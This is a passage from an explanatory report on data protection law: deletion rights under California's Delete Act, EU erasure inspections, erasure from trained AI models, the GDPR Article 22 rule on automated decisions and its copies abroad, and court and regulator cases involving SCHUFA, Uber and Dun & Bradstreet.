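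Costeja González would almost certainly have lost in an American court. The notices were true, the government had ordered their publication, and section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields search companies from liability for what others publish. Some American judges have also treated search rankings as the company's own speech.

American lawmakers have had more success with rights to delete the files companies keep on people, which do not usually stop anyone from publishing. Courts may still resist these rights, because in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down, on free speech grounds, Vermont's limits on selling records of doctors' prescriptions.

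### One request to 650 data brokers

California has gone furthest with its Delete Act of 2023, which covers data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Californians could already ask a broker to delete their data, but they had to know that the broker existed. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (May 2026) reported that about a quarter of some 570 registered brokers had received no deletion requests in the period their latest disclosures covered.

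California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) in January 2026. A resident proves that she lives in the state and enters details such as her email address and phone number. The platform immediately hashes these details (turns them into scrambled codes), according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). Since 1 August, brokers have had to download the codes, compare them with codes made from their own records, and delete any match within 45 days. They must keep checking for new requests, and a newly passed law shortens the cycle to 30 days, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

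More than 550,000 people had signed up by early October, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). For 99% of them, at least one broker had deleted data, and for 70%, at least 100 brokers had. Mayer-Schönberger worried that people would not use their rights, but whether they do seems to depend a lot on how much work it takes. The deletion figures come from the brokers' own reports, and independent audits do not begin until 2028. The law firm Kelley Drye expects failed matches to be common at brokers that file people under the brokers' own advertising identifiers, because residents cannot enter these.

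The penalty is $200 per request per day, according to Mondaq, so a broker that ignored 550,000 requests could in theory owe $110 million for a single day. CalPrivacy's early cases have been much smaller and centred on registration. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a $36,400 fine for a Virginia broker that registered late.

By European standards, the brokers' duty also has gaps. Brokers need not delete information that the government makes public, according to JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*, and this would probably include an official auction notice. The act also leaves out credit bureaus to the extent that federal credit reporting law covers them, so a lender would still see an applicant's credit history. The state's general privacy law currently lets businesses refuse to delete data they obtained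 from third parties. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a new act that will end this exemption on 1 January 2027.

### What the 2025 inspections found

In Europe, a person who wants their data erased usually has to ask each organisation separately. During 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle these requests, and the EDPB combined their results. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 replies, 431 of them from the public sector. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it as high.

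This probably makes the typical organisation look better than it is. Nine authorities ran formal investigations and got replies from everyone they contacted, but most of the others relied on voluntary answers. Four of the authorities that wrote to the most organisations had response rates between 0.6% and 14%. The EDPB suggests that some organisations did not reply because they had no procedure or feared an investigation.

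Most of the organisations that replied had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and small ones with few requests often had no procedure for handling them. Seventeen authorities found missing or incomplete procedures. Thirteen found that organisations told people too little about the right, which may partly explain why so few people use it. Staff often lacked training, and many organisations did not know how long they were entitled to keep data. More than a dozen authorities reported trouble with the exceptions to the right, which some organisations applied automatically. Some online newspapers, for example, cited freedom of expression but had no record of weighing it against the person's privacy.

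Some organisations erased less than they claimed. A few thought they had complied by letting customers close their accounts, even though the data stayed in their internal systems. Others masked part of a record and called it anonymous. Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups, which many organisations left out of erasure or waited to overwrite. Erasing data from backups is difficult because organisations keep them to recover from attacks, and editing a backup may damage it. The EDPB says an organisation that leaves a backup intact should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the data.

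The authorities that carried out enforcement actions found that refusals to erase data were mostly justified. When organisations break the rules, the fines can be small. For example, a Dutch recruitment company paid €6,000 for ignoring removal requests.

### Erasure from trained AI models

Deleting a person's data from a trained AI model is harder than deleting it from a backup, because the model usually contains no separate record to find and remove. Training slightly adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, in response to each piece of text, so one person's data has a faint effect on a great many weights that also serve other purposes. Even so, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses word for word.

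The surest way to erase someone's data is to remove it from the training set and retrain the model, which is far too expensive to do for each request. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one. This suits small models better than large language models, which developers normally train on all the data together. Other methods adjust the finished model to suppress particular information, but the information may survive. When Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods in 2024, the models retained on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget, and 83% after a routine form of compression.

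Companies therefore tend to filter a model's output without changing its weights. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that OpenAI had said it could not correct a public figure's wrong date of birth in ChatGPT and could only block output about the person. Regulators have partly accepted this limit. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority told OpenAI to let people get false statements about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible.

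Regulators have more drastic powers when a company trained the model unlawfully. The EDPB said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that an authority may order the erasure of the training data or the model if this is proportionate. The US Federal Trade Commission had already done something similar in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the face recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. The FTC acted under consumer protection law after finding that the company had misled people, and no user had to request erasure.

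California has amended its privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, so residents can argue that their right to delete covers the model itself. A company could still object that retraining a model for one person is disproportionate, and a regulator might well agree if a filter reliably kept that person's name out of the answers. But if the model can be downloaded, anyone running a copy can leave the filter out.

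## How the rule against purely automated decisions was written and copied

If software rejects someone based on accurate, current data, deleting her file doesn't help her. She needs a rule about the decision itself. The rule that the EU and many other countries now use began in France.

### The French law of 1978

In early 1974 the French public learned of SAFARI, a government plan to link all public files through a single number for each person. Le Monde ran an article titled "SAFARI, or the hunt for the French", which a 1998 report on the government website Vie publique calls resounding. The prime minister barred departments from linking more files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission of senior judges, officials and academics to propose safeguards.

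The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found few actual harms. Private agencies were offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, but they did not yet use computers to do so. The commission worried more about the future. Computers had a reputation for never making mistakes, so a computer's result could give a decision authority even if the data or reasoning behind it were wrong. The commission accepted the use of computers to prepare decisions, as long as a person really exercised judgment before making them, but it considered leaving a machine to assess human situations alone an abdication. It also foresaw that managers who could not analyze a complex model would lose power to the specialists who built it.

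Its main proposals included an independent supervisory body and a right for people to know and criticise the data about them, but not a ban on automated decisions. The law went further, and Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), bars courts from basing a decision that assesses human behaviour, even partly, on an automated profile of someone's personality. Public authorities and private companies may use such a profile for these decisions, but not as the only basis. Article 3 gives people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

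The exclusion was therefore strict for French judges, while a bank could use a credit score as long as something else contributed to the decision. Neither rule covered software that only calculated salaries, because such a calculation does not define anyone's personality.

The law also created an independent regulator, the CNIL, which could inspect systems, issue warnings and report offences to prosecutors. Public bodies had to ask for its opinion before processing personal data by computer. The criminal penalties covered undeclared systems, unlawful collection, leaks and misuse of data, but did not mention Article 2. Huq concludes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the rule had little effect in practice.

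The ban on courts using profiles has lasted, at least on paper. When France adapted its law to new EU rules in 2018, a parliamentary committee adopted an amendment by Forteza (2018), *Amendement n° CL104*, that repeated the ban in almost the same words.

### Article 15 of the 1995 directive

According to the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's *Minding the machine* (2000), only a few countries copied the French rule before the EU did, including Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992. The European Commission's 1990 first draft of the data protection directive followed the French wording closely. It gave people a right not to be subject to an administrative or private decision that assessed their conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile. The draft left out the stricter French rule for courts. It also turned the ban into an individual right, which later caused much confusion.

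The Commission gave two reasons for the rule. In 1990 it argued that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, and that they could not do so if an institution judged them only by their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. Huq calls the first reason, as Bygrave presents it, a tautology because it does not explain why a machine's decision is worse than a human one. The second reason is better, but it fits the rule badly because an official who defers too much to a computer is still part of the decision, and the rule covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing.

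The final version, Article 15 of the 1995 directive, applied only if a case met four conditions:

- Decision: somebody, or some software, had adopted a position on the person that was likely to lead to action.
- Effect: the decision had legal effects on the person or significantly affected them.
- Automation: the decision rested solely on automated processing.
- Evaluation: the processing was meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

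Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards, because it collapsed if any one condition failed. The rule did not cover a cash machine that refused to pay out because an account was empty, since the machine did not evaluate anybody's character. It did cover a refusal based on an automated analysis of the customer's payment history. Bygrave saw no obvious answer for a pension that depended only on income and assets. He also thought that "solely" could not mean without any human involvement, because people write all software and the rule would then cover nothing. In his view, a decision was still solely automated if a person approved it without actually reviewing it.

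The exceptions narrowed the right further. An organisation could let software decide in the course of making a contract if it granted the person's request or provided safeguards, such as a chance to give their point of view. The drafters assumed that people who get what they ask for have no complaint. Bygrave pointed out that a bank's software might offer someone a loan on worse terms than a full assessment would have justified, and she might never notice. National laws could create other exceptions if they included safeguards. Even someone who objected successfully could expect only a critical review of the factors behind the decision, and the organisation did not have to change any of them.

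Article 15 led to hardly any litigation. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, looked for case law on it and found none. Huq mentions a single German decision, in which the court found that credit scoring fell outside the rule. One reason is that fully automated decisions were still rare in 2000, as Bygrave noted. People also had little reason to go to court for a right that could at best get a decision reconsidered, and they may not have known that a computer had made it.

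### What the GDPR changed

The Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR kept most of the old conditions. In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a much broader version. Profiling with significant effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and had to include a human assessment. This would have covered decisions by a loan officer who looked at the file but nearly always followed the score. The member states did not accept this version, and the final text kept only "solely".

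Article 22 is still stronger than Article 15 in several ways. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing, "including profiling". The most natural reading is that profiling is only an example, so a decision about a pension would probably now qualify. *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Mendoza and Bygrave, 2017) nevertheless describes the article as a limit on decisions that use profiling. Organisations can no longer escape the rule just by granting a person's request, because the contract exception now requires that the decision be necessary for the contract and that the person can obtain human intervention. The regulation also allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

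But the GDPR added an exception for explicit consent. Huq worries that companies might routinely collect such consent, though he notes that the regulation defines consent narrowly.

The drafters also left two old problems unsolved. One was whether the rule prohibited automated decisions or only let people object to them. The directive had let each country choose, so Norway let people object, while Belgium prohibited the decisions. A regulation has to mean the same thing in every country it covers, yet the drafters reused the phrase that had allowed both readings.

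The other problem was how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The guidelines of the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party require a meaningful review by somebody who also considers other factors, but Huq points out that the GDPR gives no way to judge a review's quality. The drafters could have found a clearer formula in France, where, according to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, had recommended confirming in law that human involvement must be real and not merely formal. The French government instead relied on transparency in its digital law of 2016.

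Mendoza and Bygrave doubted that Article 22 would have much practical effect on automated profiling. In a later chapter, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave saw considerable potential in the GDPR's rules on automated decisions but called them, taken alone, an "overly narrow and ambiguous framework". He thought more general legal norms might work better.

### Why other countries copy the rule

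The best-known explanation for why other countries copied the rule is access to the European market. The Commission can issue an adequacy decision, which recognises that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send data there from the EU without special contracts or permits. This gives governments that want trade in data a strong reason to adopt a European-style law.

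Adequacy explains the spread of data protection better than the spread of this rule. The Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, which let American companies receive European data, did not include the rule. In 1998 European regulators had classed it as an additional principle for certain kinds of processing, not a basic one. Bygrave correctly predicted that the EU would not insist on it elsewhere either. The Commission recognised Canada's federal law in 2001 and Japan's in 2019, although neither contained a general rule on automated decisions. In Japan's case it reasoned that a company in the EU would usually make any such decision about Europeans and would have to follow the GDPR anyway. South Korea obtained its adequacy decision in 2021 and added a right against automated decisions only in 2023.

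Copying also saves work, because a ministry writing a whole data protection law can start from a text that foreign companies and lawyers already know, and Article 15 or Article 22 comes with it. Argentina's law of 2000 bars courts and public authorities from assessing human conduct solely on the basis of a computerised profile. The wording is close to that of the French law of 1978, but Argentina also made decisions that break the rule void, a remedy that France had left out. Uruguay's law of 2008 repeats Article 15's examples of work performance, credit, reliability and conduct.

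Treaties also provide text that countries can copy. The African Union's Malabo Convention of 2014 contains a near-copy of Article 15. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its first data protection treaty, Convention 108, in 1981 without a rule on automated decisions. The 2018 update, Convention 108+, added one. Countries outside Europe can join, and the GDPR requires the Commission to take membership of the convention into account when it considers adequacy. This gives countries a reason to join a treaty that contains the rule, even though the Commission does not demand the rule itself.

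### Five versions of the rule

| Law | What triggers the right | Must a human review the decision? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: General Data Protection Law (2018), Article 20 | A solely automated decision that affects the person's interests, including credit, work and consumer profiling | No. The person can request a review, but software may carry it out | The national data protection authority (ANPD) and the courts |
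| China: Personal Information Protection Law (2021), Article 24 | A solely automated decision with a major effect on the person's rights and interests | Not expressly. The person can demand an explanation and refuse the decision | The Cyberspace Administration and other government departments; individuals and prosecutors can sue |
| Quebec: private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 (in force 2023) | Any decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information | Partly. The person can put their case to an employee who is able to review the decision | The Commission d'accès à l'information and the courts |
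| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 (in force 2024) | A decision by a fully automated system that significantly affects the person's rights or duties | Sometimes. After a valid refusal, the organisation must normally drop the decision or take steps such as redoing it with human involvement | The Personal Information Protection Commission |
| Council of Europe: Convention 108+ (2018), Article 9 | A solely automated decision that significantly affects the person | No. Somebody must take the person's views into consideration | Each country's own supervisory authority |

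All five versions apply only to solely or fully automated decisions, so a company might try to avoid any of them by having someone rubber-stamp the system's decisions. They differ most in what a person gets after objecting.

Suppose software refuses a woman a loan. In Quebec the lender must tell her that software made the decision, however small the loan, because the act has no threshold of significance. In Brazil, which removed the requirement of a human reviewer in 2019, the lender could answer her request for a review by running another program. In China she can refuse the decision, but Article 24 does not specify what the lender must do next. In South Korea she cannot refuse it if the lender relies on her consent, a law or a contract, although she can still ask for an explanation. Convention 108+ gives her little until her country writes it into national law. The updated convention needs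 38 ratifications to take effect, and it still had too few at the start of 2025.

Quebec's version, the least like Article 22, does not give people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But someone who asks for a review there is more likely to reach a person than someone in Brazil, whose law follows the European model more closely.

### Endorsements and binding law

The survey *The right to human decision* describes a right, endorsed by many governments, to have important AI decisions, such as those on housing loans or court rulings, reviewed by people who have the final say. Most of the laws in the table grant less than this. Governments have generally promised more in their ethics guidelines than in their statutes.

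The survey names governments in very different legal positions. The EU, China and Uruguay have binding statutes. The African Union's Malabo Convention binds only the states that ratify it. In the United States, the White House said in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that people should be able to opt out in favour of a human alternative where appropriate, but the document was expressly non-binding.

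A 2019 Canadian federal directive requires government departments to have a person make the final decision in the cases with the highest impact. It binds officials but gives an applicant in Ontario no claim against a bank. The United Arab Emirates passed a data protection law in 2021 that includes a right to object to automated decisions, but more than three years later the government had not issued the regulations needed to implement it.

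In 1997 the International Labour Office published a code of practice under which employers should not base decisions about workers solely on automated processing of the workers' data. Bygrave welcomed it as a sign that the principle was spreading.

### The institutions behind the text

A legislature can copy an article quickly, but setting up a working regulator takes years and money. Brazil's president vetoed the parts of the 2018 law that would have created a data protection authority, so the government had to set it up separately. The authority's first directors took office in November 2020, about two months after the law came into force, and it could not impose penalties until August 2021. The Malabo Convention requires each party to establish an authority, but the convention took almost nine years to get the fifteen ratifications it needed to take effect, in June 2023.

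A regulator also needs some independence from the organisations it supervises. The French law of 1978 barred the CNIL's members from taking instructions from anyone. China's Cyberspace Administration can be tough on a shopping platform, but because it is part of the state, it is unlikely to be much help to someone contesting a government decision.

Quebec has had a regulator since the early 1980s, and the province strengthened enforcement when it added the new right. Courts can impose fines of up to C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious offences. People can also sue, and if a company broke the act intentionally or through gross fault, the court must award at least C$1,000 in punitive damages.

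A country outside the EU that copies the rule does not come under the EU's Court of Justice. A Brazilian judge deciding whether an employee had a real part in a refusal can read that court's rulings on similar wording, but she cannot refer a question to it and does not have to follow its answers.

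## How courts decided what the rule covers

The GDPR does not define the main terms of Article 22. The CJEU first interpreted the article in December 2023 (*To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023), more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. The main disputes have been over "decision", "solely" and "similarly significant", and over the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that people can request under Article 15. People with bad credit scores and drivers who had lost their accounts brought these disputes to court.

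### "Decision"

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that tells banks and other businesses how likely a person is to pay. It scores each person by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as those people did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

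OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and she took it to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges there saw a gap in the law if only the bank had made a decision. SCHUFA would then owe her no information about the logic of the score, and the bank might owe her that information but did not have it. They asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be the automated decision.

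In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define a decision, but under its recitals one "may include a measure", and the Court found the term broad enough to cover the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the effect on OQ was significant. The Court also thought that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

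A credit agency can no longer avoid the rule by pointing out that the bank makes the final decision, even if a loan officer signs every refusal, because the Court looked at how the agency produced the score and how heavily the bank relied on it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so the agency must qualify for one of the exceptions before it produces such a score, even if nobody objects.

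The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. It left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law validly authorised the scoring. That court knew of only one provision that might, and it had serious doubts, partly because the provision regulates the use of scores and not their production. If the provision does not validly authorise SCHUFA's scoring, the scoring automatically breaches the prohibition unless the consent or contract exception applies.

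The weak point in the ruling is the phrase "draws strongly". The Court did not need to set a threshold for it because it had a finding of near-automatic refusal before it. A bank that lends to half of its low scorers after reading their payslips would be much harder to bring within the rule. The Court's answer also mentions only credit agencies, although the same reasoning would fit a firm that sells landlords scores on prospective tenants.

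### "Solely"

Nobody claimed that a person had calculated OQ's score, so the CJEU did not have to say how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. In their 2017 guidelines, regulators had asked for a real review, "not a token review" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied that kind of test in April 2023, in the case of the four drivers who challenged the closure of their Uber accounts.

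Uber had accused them of fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and Uber said that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols told these employees to consider other facts as well as the software's findings, and WageIndicator's *March 2021* explains that the two had to agree. The procedure seems sound as described, and the lower court accepted it in 2021.

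The appeal court rejected Uber's argument about human review for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result. It also had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had, according to a passage quoted in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by the group that supported the drivers. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. It concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

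The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

Together, the guidelines and the judgment give a test for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer must be able to change the result, know enough to do so, and consider the relevant facts as well as the software's output. In practice the company has to prove this with evidence of what happened in the particular case, and a written procedure alone is not enough. Hearing the person's side is strong evidence, but it does not prove that the interviewer had the power to overrule the software. Some companies may be tempted to treat a short phone call as sufficient.

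A Dutch appeal judgment does not bind a court in Madrid or Vienna. Regulators have taken up the same problem. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* reports that in 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in a case that included automatic account closures.

### "Similarly significant"

The GDPR lists a refused loan as an example of a significant effect, and the loss of an account is not much harder to classify as one. In the Uber case, the appeal court pointed to the drivers' lost income and investments, and to the risk that a fraud allegation posed to their taxi licences. Closing the accounts also ended the drivers' contracts, which is itself a legal effect.

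Small, repeated decisions are harder to judge, because the price of one ride or the loss of one passenger hardly matters to a driver. In the linked cases over access to information from Uber and Ola, the court considered the effect of Uber's pricing as a whole and noted that successive prices determine what a driver can earn. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reports that the decisions that met the test across the three cases were assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating "fraud probability scores" and closing accounts over suspected fraud.

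Those two cases were only about information, but a Dutch foundation, Stichting WIE International, is now asking a court to rule that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation are themselves unlawful under Article 22. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of its claim, cites a preliminary estimate it commissioned from the consultancy Oxera. According to the estimate, 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, by an average of €7,508 a year. This implies that about half of the drivers did not lose, but a loss of that size would make it hard to argue that the pricing system has no significant effect.

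It is less clear how small an effect can be and still fall under the rule. In 2025 the CJEU ruled on a case about a €10-a-month phone contract but did not discuss whether losing such a contract is a significant enough effect.

The European Data Protection Board has suggested that the rule might reach further still, to recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees on a platform. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted on 17 September 2026, the Board discusses the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and how it overlaps with the GDPR. It writes that "it cannot be excluded" that showing someone particular content is a decision under Article 22, notably when the consequences for that person can be serious.

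The Board worded this sentence cautiously, and its guidance does not bind courts. The rule would be much easier to apply to a system that kept job adverts from older users than to one that picked the next music video. If a court agreed with the Board, the platform would need one of the exceptions, such as the user's explicit consent, before ranking content in that way. Most advertising would probably stay outside the rule, as Rijo points out.

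### The "logic involved" and the right to an explanation

Since before the GDPR applied, scholars had debated whether it gives people a right to an explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would effectively create one, allowing people to ask why an algorithm had reached a decision about them.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no right to an explanation existed. Only a recital mentions an explanation, and recitals are not binding by themselves. The safeguards listed in Article 22 include human intervention and the right to contest a decision, but not an explanation. Article 15 does require information about the "logic involved", but the same words appear in the articles on privacy notices, which companies usually issue before they have decided anything. The three concluded that the duty covered only how a system works in general,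 not why it refused a particular person.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed later the same year. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use her other rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted that general and individual explanations were so different, because someone who knows how a system works and what data it used about her can often see why it reached its result.

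Dutch courts moved towards the second view. In 2021 a district court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) described as the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right. The 2023 appeal judgments required information on the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight "at an aggregated level", as Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons.

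The CJEU took up the question in the case of CK, an Austrian customer whom a phone operator had refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more. The company sent nothing further, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and she had to sue again. An expert appointed by the second court thought that, to check what she was told, she needed the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated in the same way over the surrounding year.

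In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and its result. It reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why CK's disclosed score was good when the assessment behind the refusal was bad.

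The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies the duty. A company cannot refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data, for example that she would have passed with two fewer missed payments.

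An answer of that kind can be more useful than a formula. German law, for instance, forbids scores based only on address data. An applicant who learned that only a different address would have changed her score could rely on that rule.

The judgment settles most of the scholarly dispute. Goodman and Flaxman were right that a person can demand an explanation of a particular result. Wachter and her co-authors were right that Article 22 does not contain this right, but wrong that Article 15's right of access could not provide it. The Court's reasoning is closest to that of Selbst and Powles, because it based its definition of meaningful information on what a person needs to contest a decision. CK did not get everything her expert wanted. She can understand the explanation, but she may need a regulator or a judge to find out whether it is true.

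The Court ruled only on solely automated decisions, so it left open whether the right to an explanation applies when a person really does take part. The Amsterdam appeal court had limited the right to solely automated decisions, but in 2020 Austria's data protection authority had ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final choice. He also criticises the Dutch court for relying on the English and French texts of Article 15, which he thinks allow either reading. On the narrow view, a bank that gives its loan officers a real say does not have to explain the score under this part of the GDPR. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills the gap with a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems.

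### Trade secrets

SCHUFA, Uber, Ola and Dun & Bradstreet all cited trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. Uber added that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. This worry was reasonable, but Uber had used it to justify giving drivers no meaningful information. The Amsterdam court found a complete refusal neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could have disclosed part of the information and still protected their secrets. In October 2023 a court held that Uber had not followed the appeal order and set penalty payments of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

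Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that claims a trade secret must now give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

This procedure stops a company from judging its own claim to secrecy, and it gives real secrets some protection. But the person must complain or sue before anyone examines the claim, and OQ waited more than five years after her complaint for the CJEU's answer. Cases can move faster now that the law is clearer. In May 2025, three months after the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

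German courts took longer to follow. Four cases about how far SCHUFA must explain its scores were still before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, when Janal (2026) wrote *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*. The title plays on the EU principle that national courts must make EU rights effective. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that in October 2026 the court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and held that it must explain how it weighs each type of data. The court also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. A court in Dresden must now hear the four cases again.

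## How regulators enforce these rights

OQ went to court over her SCHUFA score only after the data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. Complaining to an authority is free and needs no lawyer, and an authority that takes up a complaint has powers a claimant lacks. It can demand a company's internal records, order the company to change a system for everybody, and impose a fine. In August 2026 the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers, more than six years after the complaint was made. The fine was far larger than any earlier one under Article 22.

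### From Paris to Amsterdam

On 12 June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights group, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 21 Uber drivers. Another 151 joined later, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), though the authority's 2026 decision gives the total as 171 rather than 172. The GDPR lets a non-profit group complain on behalf of people who authorise it. Such a group can compare many cases and look for a pattern that a driver who has lost an account couldn't see from their own case.

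Authorities sometimes reject complaints from such groups. The Belgian authority dismissed a complaint about the cookie banner of the broadcaster VRT because it thought noyb, which represented the complainant, was really behind it. The EDPB overturned the dismissal in July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026).

The Dutch authority led the Uber case because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority where it has its main European establishment. The CNIL took part as one of the other authorities concerned, but could not decide the case itself.

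A lead authority investigates and writes a report, and the company answers it in writing and usually at a hearing. The authority then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. The EDPB made no such decisions in 2024 or 2025, according to Mondaq, and takes this as a sign of growing consensus. Some authorities may also have chosen not to object to avoid further delay.

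The Dutch authority dealt with the drivers' complaint in three parts and imposed a fine for each:

| Date | Step | Time since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2020 | LDH complains to the CNIL | |
| 11 January 2021 | The CNIL forwards a supplementary complaint to the Dutch authority | 7 months |
| 16 April 2021 | The Dutch authority tells Uber that it is investigating data transfers | 10 months |
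| 11 December 2023 | Fine of €10 million for giving drivers poor information | 3 years 6 months |
| 22 July 2024 | Fine of €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards | 4 years 1 month |
| 17 August 2026 | Fine of €824,990,000 over automated decisions | 6 years 2 months |

The slowest stages were inside the Dutch authority. It took two years after the April 2021 notice to produce its report on data transfers, and another 15 months to issue the fine. The first fine came 17 months after Uber received the report behind it, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023). Part of this delay protects the company, which has a right to answer the accusations. Uber disputed nearly every point. For example, it argued that French drivers could be expected to read notes in English because their licence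 exam tests basic English. The authority replied that a candidate can fail the English part and still pass the exam.

An EU regulation adopted in late 2025 sets deadlines for cross-border cases. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. If these limits had applied to the Uber complaint from January 2021, the Dutch authority would have had to send the other authorities a draft by about April 2023, even with the full extension.

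### What the authority found and what Uber disputes

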